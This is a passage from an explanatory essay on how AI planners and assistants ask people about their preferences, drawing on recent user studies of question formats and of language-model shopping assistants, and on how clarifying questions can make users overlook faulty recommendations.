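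The objection remains strong where the person can't use the information, as with the toddler, or where her mistake would seriously harm someone else. Milli and colleagues hope that robots will eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but want them to err towards obedience until then. That seems right for a planner with reason to suspect a gap, because its estimate of the person's mistakes is then its least reliable estimate.

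### What a question can reveal

A planner can ask the commuter about things it has recorded, even if it has no term for friends and so can't ask whether the commuter is visiting one. The answer to "Did you mean to take the longer route?" shows whether the choice was deliberate or a slip, which is all the planner needs to decide about today's trip. If its log includes dates, it can also ask what was different about last Tuesday and last Wednesday.

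To learn her reason, the planner needs to ask an open question. A list of options such as quicker, cheaper or smoother leaves out her friend. If she has to choose from it, she may pick "smoother" because it seems the least wrong, and the planner will record a preference she doesn't have.

People seem to prefer questions that are easier to answer. *ProCompNav* (2026), which concerns robots that ask questions to identify the object a person means, compared open questions with yes-or-no questions in a study of 20 people. All 20 preferred the yes-or-no questions, which they answered in a median of 2.69 seconds, compared with 9.25 seconds for the open ones. Of the open answers in Korean, 89.1% had three words or fewer, while simulated users had written at length. Tests with simulated users may therefore exaggerate how much information an open question gets from people.

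A short answer, such as "seeing a friend", can still be enough. The planner could also start with a yes-or-no question, "Is there a reason for this route apart from travel time?", and ask her to explain only if she says yes. This question asks her directly whether the catch-all hypothesis is true, which works better than having the planner estimate its probability, because she knows whether she has another reason.

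### When people cannot state their reason

Some people can't answer when asked what they prefer. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant. For each of ten features, such as the neckline or the material, participants could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody stated all ten preferences without help. Participants gave a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Any answer that was not blank counted as a preference, so some may have been guesses.

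They also tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated customers, who could form some preferences only after seeing an example or reading an explanation. The models had up to five turns of conversation. Given a customer's full preferences at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to draw the preferences out, the customer chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% for any type of product in that setting.

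The low scores are partly due to how the researchers built the customers, and newer models may do better. The assistants' behaviour is more informative than the scores. They typically asked between six and ten questions in a conversation and gave no explanations. About 20% of GPT-5.2's questions asked customers to confirm something they had already said clearly.

Examples and explanations help a person who has not thought about a feature, such as the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts. They don't fill a gap in the assistant's own model, because the assistant can only show or explain features that its model includes. They also wouldn't help much with a Balinese farmer who can't fully explain his planting timetable. An assistant could still ask him which planting dates he would accept, and learn to respect them without an explanation. His answers would show what he wants under present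 conditions but give the assistant little basis for predicting what he would want if the pests disappeared.

### How questions change later corrections

Asking can also make people less likely to correct the assistant afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing earbuds or arranging a dinner, each with a list of firm requirements. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers, and then made a recommendation. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of the requirements. For example, if someone had chosen to install a smart lock herself, the assistant might recommend a lock that suited that choice but would arrive a week after the deadline.

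| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People accepted more of the faulty recommendations as well as more of the sound ones, and better tailoring could explain only the increase for sound ones. When a fault concerned the same part of the task as one of the assistant's questions, people accepted the recommendation 60% of the time. When it lay elsewhere, they accepted it 43% of the time, close to the rate without any questions. Answering a question about the lock's installation may have made them think the assistant had taken care of that part.

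The study used only two-option questions, and the researchers supplied the requirements. The commuter would be much quicker to notice that the car had driven past her friend's street than these participants were to notice a delivery date.

Merker and colleagues found a related effect with their robot arm. When the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, people focused on that feature, and their demonstrations varied more on the others. A question about a known feature can therefore draw attention away from an unknown one. The planner might ask the commuter whether she wants the quickest route or the cheapest. If she answers "the quickest" and then says nothing as it turns onto the direct route, it should not count her silence as agreement.
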